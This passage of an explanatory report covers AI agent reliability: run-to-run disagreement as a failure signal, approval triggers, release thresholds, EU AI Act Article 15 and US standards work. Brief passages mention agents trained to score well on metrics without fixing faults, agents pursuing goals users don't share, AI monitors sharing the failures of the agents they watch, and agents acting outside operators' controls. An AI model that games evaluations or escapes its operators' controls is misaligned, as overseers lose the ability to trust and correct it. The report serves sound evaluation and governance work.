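| Llama 3.1 70B | 49 | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 22 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88 | 21 | 12 |

Most alarms were justified for Gemini, but three in four were false for Claude, because its runs seldom disagreed by much and the study had to set a low threshold.

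Disagreement between runs scored 0.62 to 0.78 on the scale used earlier for discrimination, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study reports the best-performing measure of disagreement for each model, so a measure chosen in advance would probably do a little worse. On 100 of the questions, disagreement between three models' runs scored 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for the models' own confidence ratings.

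Agreement between runs at step 2 appears too weak a predictor of failure to justify stopping an agent there. In an analysis of 100 questions with ten runs each, it scored only 0.60 for Claude, 0.58 for Gemini, 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for Llama. With about 20 failures per model, chance alone could move these scores by 0.07, so even Claude's may mean little.

A likely reason is that, as in software repair, many early differences are harmless. With Llama, only about a quarter of pairs still matched at step 2, so early disagreement was too common to identify the failures. Runs can also agree on a bad first search. Llama got fewer questions right when its runs split by step 2 (72%, compared with 86% when they split later), but that gap gives a score of only about 0.6.

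The most useful rule in the study was to answer only when three runs gave the same answer. Under this rule, Claude answered 62 of every 100 questions, getting about 54 right and 7 or 8 wrong. Answering all 100 from a single run would have given 18 or 19 wrong answers. But the rule leaves a person to handle the other 38 questions, about 27 of which Claude would have got right on its own.

Llama and GPT-5 gained about as much or more, but Gemini gained almost nothing. Its answers were right 73% of the time when three runs agreed and 72% of the time overall. Answering every question by majority vote of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points for any model, because the runs often made the same mistake.

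These agents only searched and read, but three runs of a booking agent could buy three tickets. A company that wants to compare runs of such an agent therefore has to give each run its own copy of the database, compare the proposed changes, and apply the changes from only one run.

### When should an agent stop and ask?

In principle, an agent should ask when the expected cost of going ahead exceeds the cost of asking. If a question costs $1 in time and a wrong ticket costs $500, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error is above 0.2%.

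No current signal is precise enough for that rule. Agents' stated confidence only weakly predicts which runs will fail, and three matching runs can't distinguish a 0.2% risk from a 10% one. Simple triggers are more practical. The scaffold can require approval before any irreversible action, and the agent can be told to ask when a necessary fact is missing or two sources conflict. In the acquisition task described earlier, asking about the missing ratio would have prevented the wrong answer.

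The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives similar advice in guidance published in October 2026, which Biometric Update summarizes in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The guidance recommends giving agents minimal, temporary and revocable access, and involving people when the stakes rise. It also distinguishes what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, which would have mattered in the Replit case.

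Asking for approval too often has its own risks. At an error rate of 0.2%, a clerk who must approve every ticket sees 499 correct requests for each wrong one and may stop reading them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest thresholds for asking that depend on how critical the task is, whether the action can be undone and how much risk has built up during the session. They also warn that a second AI agent used as a monitor may be unreliable in the same ways as the first. Fixed rules avoid this problem but miss unfamiliar kinds of failure.

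Stopping can also be unfair. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* notes that an agent might decline more often when a request is unusual or in a minority language. Some customers would then wait for a person far more often than others, and accuracy figures would not show this because they count only answered requests.

### Rules for leaving a pilot

Rabanser and colleagues propose that a company set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a sandboxed pilot into production. The minimum should rise with the agent's autonomy. Princeton University's response gives the example of a customer service agent that handles money, which should meet a higher standard than an internal research assistant. Neither document gives numbers for these minimums.

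A minimum for consistency is useless without a minimum for success, because an agent that always fails would meet it. A requirement such as "succeeds on at least 95% of runs", which Rabanser and colleagues mention as a possibility, is better because it excludes such agents. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take 59 runs with no failures, or about 155 runs with three failures. A company that dislikes unpredictable results could require the same rate on every important type of task, so that success on many easy tasks doesn't obscure a few that the agent almost always fails.

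A supervised pilot can supply evidence that a laboratory test can't, because it tests the agent with the customers, wording and tools it actually encounters. If staff review 3,000 real ticket changes before they take effect and find no errors, the result supports a failure rate below 0.1% in those conditions. The company could then remove the review for cheap, reversible changes first and keep it for expensive ones.

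Evidence that an agent is stable applies only to the version tested. Rabanser and colleagues recommend automatic retesting after updates to the model, the prompt or the scaffold. Princeton University also recommends retesting at regular intervals, since newer models aren't always more reliable. A small retest can reliably detect only large declines. A developer needs about 280 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 5%, and about 2,300 runs of each to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. Most companies can't afford that many runs after every edit to a prompt, so they also have to monitor the agent for failures in use and be able to restore the previous version.

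Princeton University also recommends reporting incidents in a common format, as pilots and air traffic controllers do through the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. By pooling their records, a hundred companies could detect a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, which a single company may never see.

### Official requirements

The closest legal requirement is Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't specify a failure rate or a number of test runs.

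Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) and postponed the Act's sections on high-risk systems, including Article 15. These sections will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028 (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

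National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists stand-alone high-risk systems as including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that only changes flight bookings probably would not.

The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain technical standards, which translate phrases such as "appropriate level" into procedures. The draft standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, closed for comment on 6 January 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia. Until a final version appears, a provider has to decide for itself what level is appropriate and defend that choice.

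The main US testing body for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, offers only voluntary guidance for agents. In February 2026 it began supporting industry standards, shared protocols, and research on agents' security and identity (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). The government has since renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

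The center and two other agencies have also issued ten practices for incidents in which agents act outside their operators' controls during training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover detection, shutdown and recovery, but not how reliable an ordinary agent should be.

The Princeton researchers had asked the center for standard methods for repeated runs, altered conditions and confidence ratings. The Associated Press reported that by November the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Kapoor told the news agency that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for booking a flight.

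### Stable behaviour and good behaviour

An agent can meet every criterion in this section and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a booking agent always picks the most expensive flight that fits the passenger's request. It breaks no written rule, and it makes the same choice on every run, even when the request is reworded. After 3,000 runs without a recorded failure, the company could correctly state that the failure rate is under 0.1%, because its definition of failure leaves out the price.

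Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about their own metrics, since an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing a goal its user doesn't share. They add that developers could train agents to score well without fixing the underlying faults, and that companies could use a high score to justify releasing an agent too early.

Comparing runs becomes less helpful as agents grow steadier, because a larger share of their errors repeat across runs. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, the models were consistently wrong on 5.5% to 10% of the questions. These consistent errors made up 61% of the errors of Claude, the steadiest model, but 25% of Llama's.

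A steady error also affects every customer in the same situation, whereas a random one affects only some of them. But a steady error is easier to find once someone checks for it, because any one of those cases will show it. In the booking example, a reviewer would see the problem by comparing one passenger's fare with the cheaper flights in the search results.
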